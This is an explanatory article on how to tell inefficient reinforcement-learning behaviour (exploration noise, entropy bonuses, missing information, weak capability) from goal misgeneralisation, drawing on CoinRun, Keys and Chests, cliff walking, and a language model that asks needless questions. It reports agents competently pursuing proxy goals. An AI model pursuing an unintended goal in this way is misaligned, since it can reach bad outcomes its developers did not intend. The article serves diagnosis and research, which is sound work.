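# Benign explanations of inefficient agent behaviour that mimic objective misalignment

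## What separates an inefficient agent from one with the wrong objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers choose the reward rather than the behaviour itself, and trained agents often have habits that nobody asked for, such as taking detours, dawdling, or picking up objects they have no use for. These habits may be a symptom of objective misalignment, in which the agent's behaviour serves a goal other than the one its designers intended. They may also come from how the agent explores, what it can observe, or a lack of skill, and an observer who sees only the odd behaviour will often find it hard to tell which.

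An agent in a grid world, a small simulated floor divided into squares, must reach a charging station eight steps away in a straight line. In many episodes (attempts from start to finish), it leaves the route halfway, steps on a blue tile two squares to the side, then returns and continues to the station. It was never rewarded for touching blue tiles. The detour could mean that the agent's objective includes reaching the tile, or that it navigates badly.

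### Inefficient by what measure?

At every step the agent is in some state, which here means its square and anything else about the grid that affects what happens next. It takes an action, here a move up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it chooses an action in each state. Each move brings a reward, a single number; suppose that arriving at the station pays 1 and every other move pays 0. Training tries to raise the return, the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ the return is

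$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the direct walk of eight steps earns $0.95^7$, or about 0.70. The detour adds four steps, two out and two back, and earns $0.95^{11}$, about 0.57. The difference of 0.13 is the agent's regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define expected regret as the shortfall of a policy's expected return from that of the best policy:

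$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi') - V^R(\pi)$$

$V^R(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under the reward function $R$. An agent that makes the detour in half its episodes has an expected regret of about 0.065.

Whether the detour is inefficient depends on the $R$ in that formula and on the discount $\gamma$ inside $V$. If $\gamma = 1$, both routes have a return of exactly 1, so there is no inefficiency to explain. A penalty for each step would make the detour inefficient again. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), the agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 on every other move, so without discounting, four extra steps reduce the return by 0.4. The reward could also favour the detour. Suppose it included a bonus for the first visit to the blue tile, which the agent reaches on its sixth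 step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a bonus above about 0.17 would give the detour the higher return and make the straight walk the inefficient route.

The best achievable return also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose a door across the direct route is shut in some episodes, and the agent can see it only from the blue tile. Going to look may then be the right choice, even in episodes where the door turns out to be open and someone with a full map would count four wasted steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' basic definition compares the agent with a policy that observes the whole layout. For agents that see less, they have to allow for regret that no single policy could have avoided. Calling a route inefficient therefore means that it falls short under a stated reward and discount, for an agent with stated information, and the claim may be false if any of these is left out.

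### Competent at the wrong thing

The standard demonstration of a wrong objective comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as well as before.

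Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the agent now appears to optimise the behavioural objective. Reaching the right-hand end was a proxy goal because it required the same behaviour as getting the coin on every training level, but different behaviour once the coin moved. A further experiment, with an end wall that the agent could walk through, narrowed the proxy to "move right". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment over ten training runs and added a control in which the coin was invisible at test. The agents scored almost exactly what they had scored with a visible coin, so they had apparently collected coins only by bumping into them on the way.

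Langosco and colleagues separately counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, as failures of capability. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it often had a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner and was repeatedly penalised, although its observations included its past rewards and it could in principle have noticed. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have scored by doing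 nothing or moving at random.

The CoinRun agent forgoes the reward, whereas the grid agent that visits a blue tile still reaches its charger, only late. Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, is closer to the grid case. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key is a sound policy. At test there are twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collects all the keys before it opens the last chest. Collecting the surplus keys takes time, which lowers the discounted return but not the total reward for the episode. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only display its inventory.

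The training history favours a wrong objective as the explanation for the surplus keys, though an observer could easily attribute them to poor planning. During training, collecting keys was associated with reward, and keys gave the learning algorithm more frequent successes to build on than chests did. No one has reported a similar history for the blue tile, which is a reason for caution about inferring that the agent has a goal involving it.

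Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report a similar case in a language model in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. They report that the model always asked the user at least one question, even when none was needed, and they treat this as a misgeneralised goal. The behaviour wasted only one turn of the conversation, and it seems equally accurate to say that Gopher copied the form of ten examples that all contained questions.

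### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is the usual name for what happened in CoinRun, and the two groups who popularised the term in 2022 define it differently. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralises its goal if, in an environment unlike those it trained in, it acts in a goal-directed way but earns little of the intended reward. (They make "goal-directed" precise by calculating whether a reward-seeking agent or an unoptimised rule better explains the agent's path.)

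For goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with the effort of teaching it from scratch. Tuning can mean a better prompt or a little further training on a small amount of data. The goal has misgeneralised if the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its untuned behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. On this account, an agent that could not have done the task has failed for lack of capability, even if its behaviour looked purposeful.

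The added condition changes how real cases are classified. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained with a fixed coin might not recognise the coin when it appears elsewhere. If so, the agent's run to the end of the level still counts as goal misgeneralisation under their definition. Under the stricter definition, the classification depends on how much further training the agent needs before it collects coins placed in mid-level. If a little is enough, the agent already had the necessary skills, but if it needs as much as a fresh agent would, the problem was its vision or its skills. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents went on to collect coins wherever they lay. This shows that the network can learn the intended task, but not how quickly the original agent could have learned it.

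The stricter definition is more useful for interpreting a detour, because the observer has to ask whether the agent could have taken the short route at all. It is also harder to apply, since "quickly" has no fixed threshold and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), also distinguishes incapacity from goal misgeneralisation, but it formally defines a robustly capable agent as one with an optimal policy under every possible shift in its environment, a standard few trained agents will ever meet exactly.

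Neither of the 2022 definitions refers to the agent's internal workings. Shah and colleagues say that a model can have a goal in their sense without any internal representation of it, or any desire. Saying that the agent "wants" the blue tile is therefore shorthand for saying that it behaves as one would expect of an agent rewarded for reaching the tile.

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for a convincing example. The model should behave well in training but badly in the new setting, without any further tuning. It should visibly keep clear capabilities in the new setting. It should also score close to the best possible there on some non-trivial task other than the intended one. The CoinRun agent meets all three requirements. The agent in the grid has trouble with the third. If it steps on the blue tile in half its episodes, it is mediocre both at visiting the tile and at reaching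 the charger, and an observer who wants to attribute a goal to it will have to find one it is good at achieving. It may not meet the first requirement either, because the detour could have been present throughout training.

A detour that persists in the training levels needs a somewhat different explanation from the CoinRun failure, because it lowered the agent's reward throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that training uses finite effort and often stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal. Suppose the tile appears in one level out of ten and the agent always goes to it. Its regret averaged over all levels is then about 0.013, so a training run that ends within 0.02 of the optimum can leave the detour in place. The same tolerance can also leave a wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, for returns scaled between 0 and 1, that a policy that follows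 the proxy goal everywhere can still count as approximately optimal if distinguishing levels (those where the proxy goal and the true goal call for different behaviour) make up no larger a share of training than this tolerance. A good training score is therefore compatible both with a slightly inefficient agent and with one that will go badly wrong when the levels change.

### Why the remedies differ

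The distinction between the two failures is older than the term goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 distinguished benign failures, where a system performs poorly because it cannot handle a new situation, from malign ones, where it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. "Benign" describes only the cause, so a benign failure can still be dangerous, as when a robot loses its way on a motorway.

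An agent with the wrong objective can still do more harm than an inefficient one. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent risks only accidents caused by its incompetence. In a small example of this, the agent that followed its misleading partner from sphere to sphere did far worse than a random policy because it navigated so well.

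Fixing one failure can therefore make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow each action, and a reward model estimates how much reward each state will bring, which lets the agent choose among possible futures. Improving the transition model will probably make an incompetent agent behave better, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

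If the agent in the grid wrongly believes that the way to the station leads past the blue tile, because its transition model is wrong about a wall, correcting that model removes the detour. If instead its reward model assigns the tile a value of 0.3, correcting the transition model will make the agent reach the tile more reliably, perhaps including tiles it previously failed to find. A developer who mistakes the second agent for the first will see better navigation and may well count it as progress.

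Fixing a wrong goal usually requires changing the training levels or the reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. Those levels work because they penalise running to the end for its own sake, so they would do little for an agent that was after the coin from the start and kept falling into pits. Mistaking inefficiency for a wrong goal also does harm, though less dramatically. A team that treats every erratic movement as evidence of a goal will redesign rewards that were fine, when it could have switched off the random exploration and looked again.

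### Which explanation to expect

It would help to know how often odd behaviour comes from a wrong goal, but we can't tell from the early demonstrations. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, so we can learn little from them about how common it is.

More recent work suggests that simple agents behave fairly consistently in unfamiliar surroundings. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen as goals, and recorded which it reached first in over 100 episodes per pair. Training had not determined these choices, but when Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more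 frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. The agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape generally mattered more than colour.

An agent that keeps returning to one object may therefore have a stable preference for it, and in the running example it would be worth checking whether the charging station looks like a blue tile. But the experiment measured which object an agent reached, not how directly it got there, and an agent with consistent preferences can still take a poor route to what it prefers.

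For language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put a similar question in statistical terms. They gave models the same task many times over, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

An agent's error can be divided into bias, which recurs from attempt to attempt, and variance, which changes. In multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, the longer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic ones on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of capable systems on long tasks may come to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The distinction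 matters in practice because combining several attempts reduces variance but not bias.

Bias, or consistent error, isn't enough to show that an agent taking a detour has the wrong objective. An agent with a wrong map goes wrong in the same way every time, even though its objective may be exactly what the designers intended. High variance is a better sign that an agent has no rival goal, though an agent with a rival goal can also be clumsy.

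Six ordinary causes could also have put the agent on the blue tile, and an evaluator has to consider them before deciding whether it has the wrong objective. Exploration noise, the random actions that a training algorithm adds so that the agent tries things it does not yet think best, can carry it onto the tile by chance. An entropy bonus, extra reward in training for keeping the choice of action random, can make a wandering route earn more reward than a straight one. Risk aversion can lead the agent to detour over the tile because the direct route, though faster on average, sometimes ends badly. Missing or mistaken information can make the tile look like part of the shortest route, or make it a sensible place to check from. Too little training can leave a habit that more practice would have removed. Limited ability can prevent the agent from taking the shortest route, whatever its objective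 and however long it trains.

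## How does random exploration produce detours?

The random actions that a training algorithm adds for exploration can lengthen an agent's route in two ways. A random step may push the agent off course. The agent may also learn a longer route because that route is safer when some steps are random. A learned detour looks much more deliberate than a random misstep, and it continues after the random steps stop.

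### Random steps on a direct route

A simple and popular scheme is epsilon-greedy exploration. At each step the agent takes its highest-rated action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks any of its actions at random, including the highest-rated one. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes the resulting policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(s)]$$

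Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $a^*(s)$ is the highest-rated action in state $s$, and the last factor is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes the highest-rated action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

These random steps lengthen the agent's path even after it has learned the shortest route. In the windy gridworld, a textbook exercise in which a crosswind pushes the agent upwards, the shortest route to the goal takes 15 steps. An agent trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ found this route, but its episodes still averaged about 17 steps because it kept exploring.

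Execution noise is a much less convincing explanation for repeated visits to one place. To reach the blue tile, the agent heading for the charging station has to make four forward moves and two sideways ones, which can come in 15 orders. If it always prefers to move forward and goes sideways only by accident, each order has a probability of $0.025^2 \times 0.925^4$, and together they come to about 0.7%. Longer accidental routes add little. Halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the probability to about 0.2%, because the detour takes two accidents. Accidental moves therefore can't explain an agent that visits the tile in half its episodes.

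### Learning to keep away from a cliff

Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, show how random steps can change the route an agent learns. Both keep a table of action values, in which $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, and the algorithm then moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target. The update in Q-learning is

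$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

and in Sarsa it is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The Q-learning target uses the value of the highest-rated action in the new state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. The Sarsa target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random. Q-learning therefore estimates what an action is worth if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, while Sarsa estimates what it is worth if the agent keeps exploring.

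The difference matters in cliff walking, a standard textbook example. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

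Suppose an agent moves right along the edge and lands on a square eight steps from the goal. If its estimates are already correct for an agent that makes no mistakes, moving right from there is worth −8, moving up or left is worth −10, and moving down is worth −113 (the fall, then 13 steps from the start). The Q-learning target for the move onto this square is −1 − 8 = −9. The Sarsa target is also −9 if the agent next moves right, but it is −114 if the agent randomly steps off the cliff. Averaged over the agent's possible next moves, the Sarsa target is about −11.7. Under Sarsa, each square beside the cliff lowers the estimated value of the edge route in this way, and repeated updates carry the losses back along the route until turning away from the cliff early has the higher value.

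For an agent that keeps exploring, that turn is correct. It has a 2.5% chance of stepping down at each of the ten exposed squares, so the chance of falling in one pass along the edge is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. Since a fall sends it back to try again, it falls about 0.29 times for every completed trip and loses 29 points on average. The top row adds only four steps. A route one row back from the edge takes 15 steps and is also much safer than the edge, because the agent has to slip twice to fall.

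In the textbook's learning curves, which cover 500 episodes, Sarsa settles at roughly −25 points per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50. Q-learning has learned the shorter route but does worse because its agent keeps falling off the edge. If the random steps stopped, the Q-learning agent would score −13 and a Sarsa agent on the top row −17. In a similar grid with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Jensen also found that the highest-valued actions led the Q-learning agent along the edge and the Sarsa agent at a safe distance from it. These actions exclude the random steps, so the detour is part of what the Sarsa agent has learned.

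Both methods learn the edge route if $\varepsilon$ falls gradually to zero. For Sarsa, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) requires that exploration fade away while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, Sarsa settles on the values of the exploring policy, and more training doesn't bring the agent back to the edge. The agent is maximising its average return, which includes the effects of its own random moves, and its objective has no built-in aversion to risk.

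### Where to expect a learned detour

The best policy for an agent that explores is also the ordinary best policy for a different environment. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, prove this by moving the noise out of the agent and into the world. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the new environment has

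$$P_\varepsilon(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} P(s' \mid s,b)$$

with the rewards blended in the same way. In effect the floor has become slippery, and an agent that keeps away from the cliff is behaving optimally on a slippery floor.

Shani and colleagues also define the loss from acting at random once in a given state and optimally afterwards. On the edge square in the example above, the four moves are worth −8, −10, −10 and −113, an average of about −35, so one random action there loses about 27 points. On open floor, a random move loses only 1.5 steps on average. An evaluator who knows the environment can therefore work out in advance where exploration gives the agent a reason to take a detour. If there is a pit beside the direct route to the charging station, the agent may visit the blue tile because it lies on the safer path.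 The visit needs another explanation if the floor between the agent and the station is open.

Noise can also change where an agent ends up. Shani and colleagues built a version of the cliff maze in which reaching the goal was worth 1 and a fall ended the episode with a reward of −1. The first three squares above the cliff gave a reward so small that collecting it forever was worth about 0.01. To reach the goal, the agent had to pass through a bottleneck between the two halves of the maze. With 30% of its actions random, its best policy was to stay in the left half and never try to reach the goal. An observer could easily conclude that the agent had no interest in the goal, although the reward for reaching it was a hundred times what the agent could collect by staying. When the researchers reduced the noise to 10% in and around the bottleneck, the algorithms that took their own exploration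 into account earned higher returns.

### The same detour for another reason

An agent can also keep away from the cliff without taking its own random steps into account. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced G-learning, which resembles Q-learning but adds a penalty when the policy departs from uniformly random behaviour. The penalty for taking action $a$ is

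$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)}$$

where $\rho$ is the random policy and $\beta$ grows as training proceeds. Fox and colleagues wanted to prevent the algorithm from committing itself to a firm choice on the basis of a few noisy samples. (An entropy bonus also rewards randomness, but usually does so throughout training.)

Next to a cliff, the agent has to rule out the downward move, which counts as a departure from random behaviour. Further away, it can move almost at random with little danger, so the longer route carries a smaller penalty for such departures. In the cliff grid that Fox and colleagues used, the penalty was 1 for a step and 5 for a fall, and $\beta$ reached 0.25 after 250,000 steps. Even then, ruling out one move in four and choosing evenly among the rest added a penalty of $\log(4/3)/0.25$, or about 1.15, at every square beside the cliff, which is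 slightly more than the penalty for a step. G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa that averages over possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes.

As $\beta$ grows, G-learning turns into Q-learning, so its preference for the longer route should fade even if the agent still takes 10% of its actions at random. A Sarsa agent, by contrast, will keep its detour as long as $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1. A developer can't identify the cause of a detour from the route alone, but can from the training algorithm and its settings, which are usually available to them.

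### Switching the randomness off

The obvious test for exploration is to set $\varepsilon$ to zero, watch the agent again, and then train it further with less noise. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of the detour | Exploration off at evaluation | Further training with less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | Disappears at once | Becomes rarer |
| A route learned around the noise | Stays | Disappears, if the agent tries the short route again |
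| Something on the detour that the agent values | Stays | Stays |

An agent's score should improve when exploration is turned off, whether or not it has learned a detour, so it is important to look at the route as well as the score. Shani and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal under epsilon-greedy noise, reducing the noise never lowers its return and almost always raises it, even though the policy stays the same. In five Atari games, all three algorithms they compared scored higher with 0.1% random actions in testing than with 1% in training. The guarantee does not extend to Gaussian noise, which researchers often add to continuous actions such as joint torque, though returns rose in all six simulated control tasks they tried.

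Setting $\varepsilon$ to exactly zero can also create odd behaviour. After losing a life in the Atari game Breakout, the player must press "Fire" to launch the next ball. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that an agent that always chooses some other action at that moment will wait for ever, whereas a few random actions would restart the game. (Greedy agents can also loop because their observations don't distinguish between two situations, which is a problem of missing information.)

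Many deep reinforcement-learning agents have no $\varepsilon$ to switch off. Algorithms such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so randomness is part of the learned policy. An evaluator can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one, known as greedy evaluation. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two on identical checkpoints in eight games from ProcGen, the suite that includes CoinRun, and measured a uniformly random policy on the same unseen levels. Some of the average scores were:

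| Game | Sampled | Greedy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |

In Miner, agents that scored five times as well as chance fell below chance when they were made greedy, meaning that they always took their most probable action. This happened in all six training runs. An evaluator who saw only the greedy agents would conclude that they had learned nothing. In Fruitbot, the greedy agents did better in every run. Keshari's agents were fairly weak, and most had trained for 8 million steps, but the greedy version still fell below chance in Heist after 25 million steps.

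The most likely explanation for the collapse in Miner is that a greedy agent always picks the most probable action, even when its lead is narrow, and can repeat a failing sequence of moves that random variation would have broken. Keshari also considered whether the cause was that several of ProcGen's 15 actions can have the same effect. The agent may then not choose the behaviour its policy favours, because that behaviour's probability is split between equivalent actions. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions changed the chosen behaviour on 38% of steps in Miner but did not raise the score. This makes the split a less likely cause but does not prove that repetition is responsible.

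Other agents have shown similar reversals. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) describes game-playing agents in which a slow channel guides a faster one. In Space Invaders, the guided agents appeared to have collapsed under greedy choice, scoring about 15 to 18. With sampling, they scored in the same range as the unguided agent, at 107 to 117. In Enduro, sampling lowered the guided agents' scores from 5 or 6 to below 1.

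Greedy and sampled behaviour are nearly the same when one action has most of the probability. Of Keshari's eight games, Starpilot had the most concentrated policies, and the two methods scored about the same there. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) also reports similar results from both methods. It attributes this partly to a policy so sharply peaked that sampling almost always picks the same action as greedy selection.

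If the probabilities are spread out, it is worth recording the agent under both sampling and greedy choice. A detour that appears only under sampling probably comes from random steps, while one that appears only under greedy choice may be a product of the evaluation method. Recordings of ProcGen agents probably contain random steps, because sampling is the norm there. Keshari checked twelve published codebases and found that all eleven that tested on unseen levels sampled the actions of agents of this kind. Nine of the eleven did so without an explicit choice in the evaluation code.

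### Training on with less noise

If the detour remains when exploration is off, the next step is to continue training with less noise. This can fail because an agent that has learned to avoid the cliff edge has low value estimates for the squares along it, and can correct them only by visiting those squares again. If $\varepsilon$ drops straight to zero, a Sarsa agent on the top row may never return to the edge and so keep its detour, even though random moves no longer make the edge dangerous. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), a set of lecture notes, warns that reducing $\varepsilon$ too fast can leave favourable states unevaluated. Reducing $\varepsilon$ more slowly helps, as does starting some episodes on the edge.

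Too little exploration can make an agent appear to have the wrong goal. Jensen trained Q-learning agents in a grid with two goals, one worth 20 points and the other 50. Agents that never explored were more likely to settle for the smaller reward, because they found it first and did not look further. If an agent in the cliff grid still takes the long route after training without noise, it may likewise be because it hasn't tried the shorter one.

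The result is easier to interpret with two copies of the agent, one that continues training with less noise and one that continues for the same number of steps with the noise unchanged. If the detour disappears from both, the agent probably just needed more practice. If it disappears only from the copy with less noise, it was an adaptation to exploration. If both copies keep it, even after starting some episodes on the short route, exploration is an unlikely cause, and it becomes more plausible that the agent values something along the way. For a small Sarsa agent, another test is to switch to the Q-learning update and continue training with $\varepsilon$ unchanged. The new targets no longer include the reward lost to random steps, so a detour that the agent learned because of that loss should disappear.

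## How can an entropy bonus make wandering pay?

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for choosing actions at random, so a longer, less direct route can earn more reward in training than a short one. Epsilon-greedy exploration also produces random actions, but they lose the agent reward.

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

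It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and $\ln k$ if the agent chooses evenly among $k$ actions. Four equally likely moves give $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward at every step, with a weight $\alpha$ known as the temperature:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in 2018. Its actor network chooses actions, and its critic network estimates their value.

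### Soft values and temperature

Under this objective, the value of a state includes the bonuses the agent can still collect. This is its soft value:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The policy with the highest soft value is the Boltzmann policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. (Rawat points out that economists use the same formula to model how people choose among a set of options.) With this policy, the soft value becomes

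$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much a difference in value matters. An action worth 0.2 more than another is about 55 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.05$, but only 1.5 times as likely at $\alpha = 0.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Where $k$ actions are equally good, the agent chooses evenly among them, and the formula gives $V = Q + \alpha \ln k$. Having a choice is therefore worth $\alpha \ln k$ to the agent, even if it doesn't affect the reward.

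### When loitering pays

Suppose the agent heading for the charging station loses 0.1 on every move before it arrives, as in Brown and Young's mazes, and there is no discounting. If it wanders on open floor, choosing evenly among four moves, it collects an entropy bonus of $\alpha \ln 4$ per step. Each step of wandering earns $\alpha \ln 4 - 0.1$, which is positive once $\alpha$ exceeds $0.1/\ln 4$, or about 0.072. Above that temperature, the agent does best by staying away from the station until the time limit. An observer could easily conclude that it dislikes the station or has a goal of keeping itself running.

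Discounting raises the threshold. With $\gamma = 0.95$, delaying the station's reward of 1 loses the agent a further 0.05 per step, so the threshold for loitering near the station is about 0.108. Without discounting, the threshold is about 0.144 in a passage with only two equally good moves, so wandering is more worthwhile on open floor than in corridors.

Below the threshold the agent finishes, though often by an indirect route. If there is no discounting and every move has a predictable effect, multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities along a route gives a probability proportional to $e^{G/\alpha}$, where $G$ is the route's total reward. The straight walk is a single route of eight steps. There are 15 six-step routes to the blue tile and 15 six-step routes from there to the station, so 225 twelve-step routes cross the tile. Each earns 0.4 less in total than the straight walk. Together they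 are $225\,e^{-0.4/\alpha}$ times as likely as the straight walk, or about 8% as likely at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 74% as likely at $\alpha = 0.07$.

This calculation would be the same without the blue tile. On a symmetrical floor, the square two steps to the other side of the straight route lies on as many routes as the tile, so the agent should visit both equally often. If the agent visits the tile far more often than the matching square, the entropy bonus doesn't explain the difference.

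Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, produced loitering in a chain of five squares. The agent started at the left end, lost 0.05 per step, and could finish only by reaching the right end. Its action was a number from −1 to 1, and it moved right only if that number was at least 0.8. For continuous actions, entropy is an integral instead of a sum, and a uniform distribution over a range of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, uniformly random actions therefore earned a bonus of $0.2 \ln 2$, or about 0.14, per step. This gave the agent a net gain of about 0.09 for each step it stayed, and SAC made hardly any progress towards finishing.

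They also found loitering in a simulated two-legged robot, which could earn 300 points by walking to a distant destination and lost 100 if it fell. Partway through training, the robot did the splits and stayed on the ground. This kept the episode going to its limit of 1,600 steps and let the robot collect the entropy bonus throughout. Someone who saw only the posture might suspect a broken gait or a strange goal.

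In both tasks, the agent can end or prolong an episode. The underlying problem, which Yu and colleagues call reward inflation, is that the agent receives the bonus on every step before an episode ends and none afterwards. The entropy of continuous actions is negative when the policy concentrates them in a narrow range, which instead gives the agent a reason to finish too early. When Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, SAC did as well as versions without the inflated reward.

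The loitering calculation applies only if the agent's value estimates include future entropy. Many algorithms, including the usual form of PPO, use entropy only when they update the policy. This keeps the current choice random but gives the agent no reason to seek out states where it can act randomly later. Deep reinforcement-learning code often labels both uses "entropy bonus", so an evaluator has to check which one the training run used.

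The temperature may also change during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual modern practice, where SAC raises $\alpha$ when the policy is less random than a chosen target and lowers it when the policy is more random. With this adjustment, the agent in the chain eventually learned to finish, and the walking robot gradually stopped doing the splits. An evaluator needs the value of $\alpha$ over the whole run because a behaviour can continue after the bonus that produced it is gone.

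### Converging on the wrong action

An entropy bonus can also make an agent choose a bad outcome over a good one. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a two-step problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent first picks a number from −1 to 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad state. In the good state, a second number within 0.1 of zero earns 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best policy is to enter the good state and then pick a number within 0.1 of zero.

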